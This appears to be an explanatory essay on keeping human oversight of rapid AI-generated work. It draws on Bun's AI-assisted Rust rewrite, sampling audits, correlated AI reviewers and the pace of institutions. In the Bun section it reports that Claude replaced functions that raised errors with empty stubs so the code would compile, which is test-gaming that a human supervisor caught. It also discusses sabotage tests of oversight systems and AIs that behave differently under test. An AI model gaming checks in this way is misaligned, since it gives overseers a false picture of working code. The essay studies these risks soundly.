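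The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says writing the code took about two days. Most of the remaining time was spent getting it to work and pass the tests, so checking and fixing took longer than writing, even though AI did most of both.

Human review was therefore much less thorough than usual, though automated testing remained extensive. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked nearly the same in both languages. Rust leaves that kind of line out of the version released to users, and this one included an action that Bun needed. As a result, the program worked in the version developers use for testing but failed in the released one.

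Sumner's supervision also mattered. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile into a runnable program, it began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He noticed and changed the instructions. If compiling had been the only test, the code would have passed and done nothing useful.

Bun was unusually easy to check because it had two advantages that a new invention would lack. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Claude translated it so closely that engineers who understood the old code could follow the new code.

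### Checking can be easier than finding

Reviewers don't always need to be as clever as the system they are checking. It takes some trial and error to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but only a few seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 is right. The Riemann proof is a more dramatic example, since people had sought one for 167 years.

This advantage is largest when a mechanical check exists. But no program can establish that a drug will be safe after ten years of use or that a military plan is wise. In such cases a persuasive wrong answer can look as good as a right one, and telling them apart may take as long as it always has.

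Confirming that something works can also be much easier than ruling out hidden problems. Someone can check whether a program adds 2 and 3 correctly by running it. But if the program accepts any two 64-bit numbers, it has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a hidden fault might appear for only one of them. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for properties that someone has thought to specify.

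### Using AI to follow AI

AI can also help people keep up. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof by more than 99% within days. In the queue example, reviewers could keep up if an AI correctly identified 8 of the 20 daily results as safe to accept without human review.

Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta and one of Chan's coauthors, says people already need AI to monitor the work of AI agents (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, on the South Korean site iNews24). The paper Song wrote with Chan and others warns that automated AI research could lead to a loss of human oversight.

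But people then have to trust the helper. With the shortened proof, they didn't have to trust Claude, because Lean checked the result. No tool like Lean can confirm that an AI's summary of a business plan includes everything important.

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers together miss 1%, but if they overlook the same flaws, they still miss 10%. Copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same flaws. Different models should do better, though much of their training text is the same.

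People can test these helpers before relying on them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight systems catch it. This would measure how well the systems detect known kinds of sabotage. People would learn less about methods nobody had thought to try, or about a helper that behaved differently when it recognised a test.

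Relying on AI can also leave people understanding less themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who used AI understood the tools less well and, on average, were not significantly faster.

### Refusing to use unchecked results

People could also refuse to act on anything they haven't checked. Any result that required their cooperation could then take effect only after they had examined it, and the speed of human review would limit progress. In the queue example, people would use 12 results a day and leave the other 8 waiting.

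Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule that research teams at AI companies must be able to explain their own work. Independent auditors would choose pieces of research and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. A team that couldn't explain its work well enough would have to stop until it could. Team members would need to understand the design thoroughly, but would not have to explain the inner workings of AI models better than the rest of the industry can.

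Auditing a random sample of projects would take far less time than auditing all of them, but it would be better at detecting a general decline in understanding than at catching a single dangerous project. If people at a large company didn't understand a fifth of its projects, 20 random audits would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of those. If only one project out of 400 were dangerous, the same 20 audits would have only a 5% chance of including it. Auditors could improve those odds by choosing the most important projects, if they could tell which those were.

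Competition also discourages waiting, because a company that used only the 12 checked results would fall behind a rival that used all 20. Even without pressure from a rival, the company that He and colleagues studied let nearly a third of its pull requests go without human review to keep up with its own output.

Refusal also works only while the AI needs people's permission. An agent that can already run programs, spend money or send messages may act before anyone has reviewed its plan, so refusal depends on controlling what the agent can access.

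### How quickly institutions can respond

Even if people understood a result at once, governments might not act on it in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

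The problem is that people's thinking and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Many institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest may help explain why it held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If progress were ten times as fast, those 15 days would contain five months of progress at the old rate, and a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of it.

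Governments can shorten such schedules in an emergency, and AI advisers could quickly draft rules or compare policies. But some delays serve a purpose. The agency's staff spent part of that month examining the vaccine data, and people might later regret skipping that kind of checking. Officials would still need time to read the advice, argue about it and win public consent.

The pressure would vary by field. Drug regulators would probably have more time than officials who defend computer networks, because drug development depends more on slow experiments.

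MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing institutions before the acceleration begins. But it is hard to write rules for particular inventions in advance, because people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent AI will think of (Vingean uncertainty). Governments could instead base rules on things they can observe, such as how much computing power a project uses or which outside systems its agents can control.
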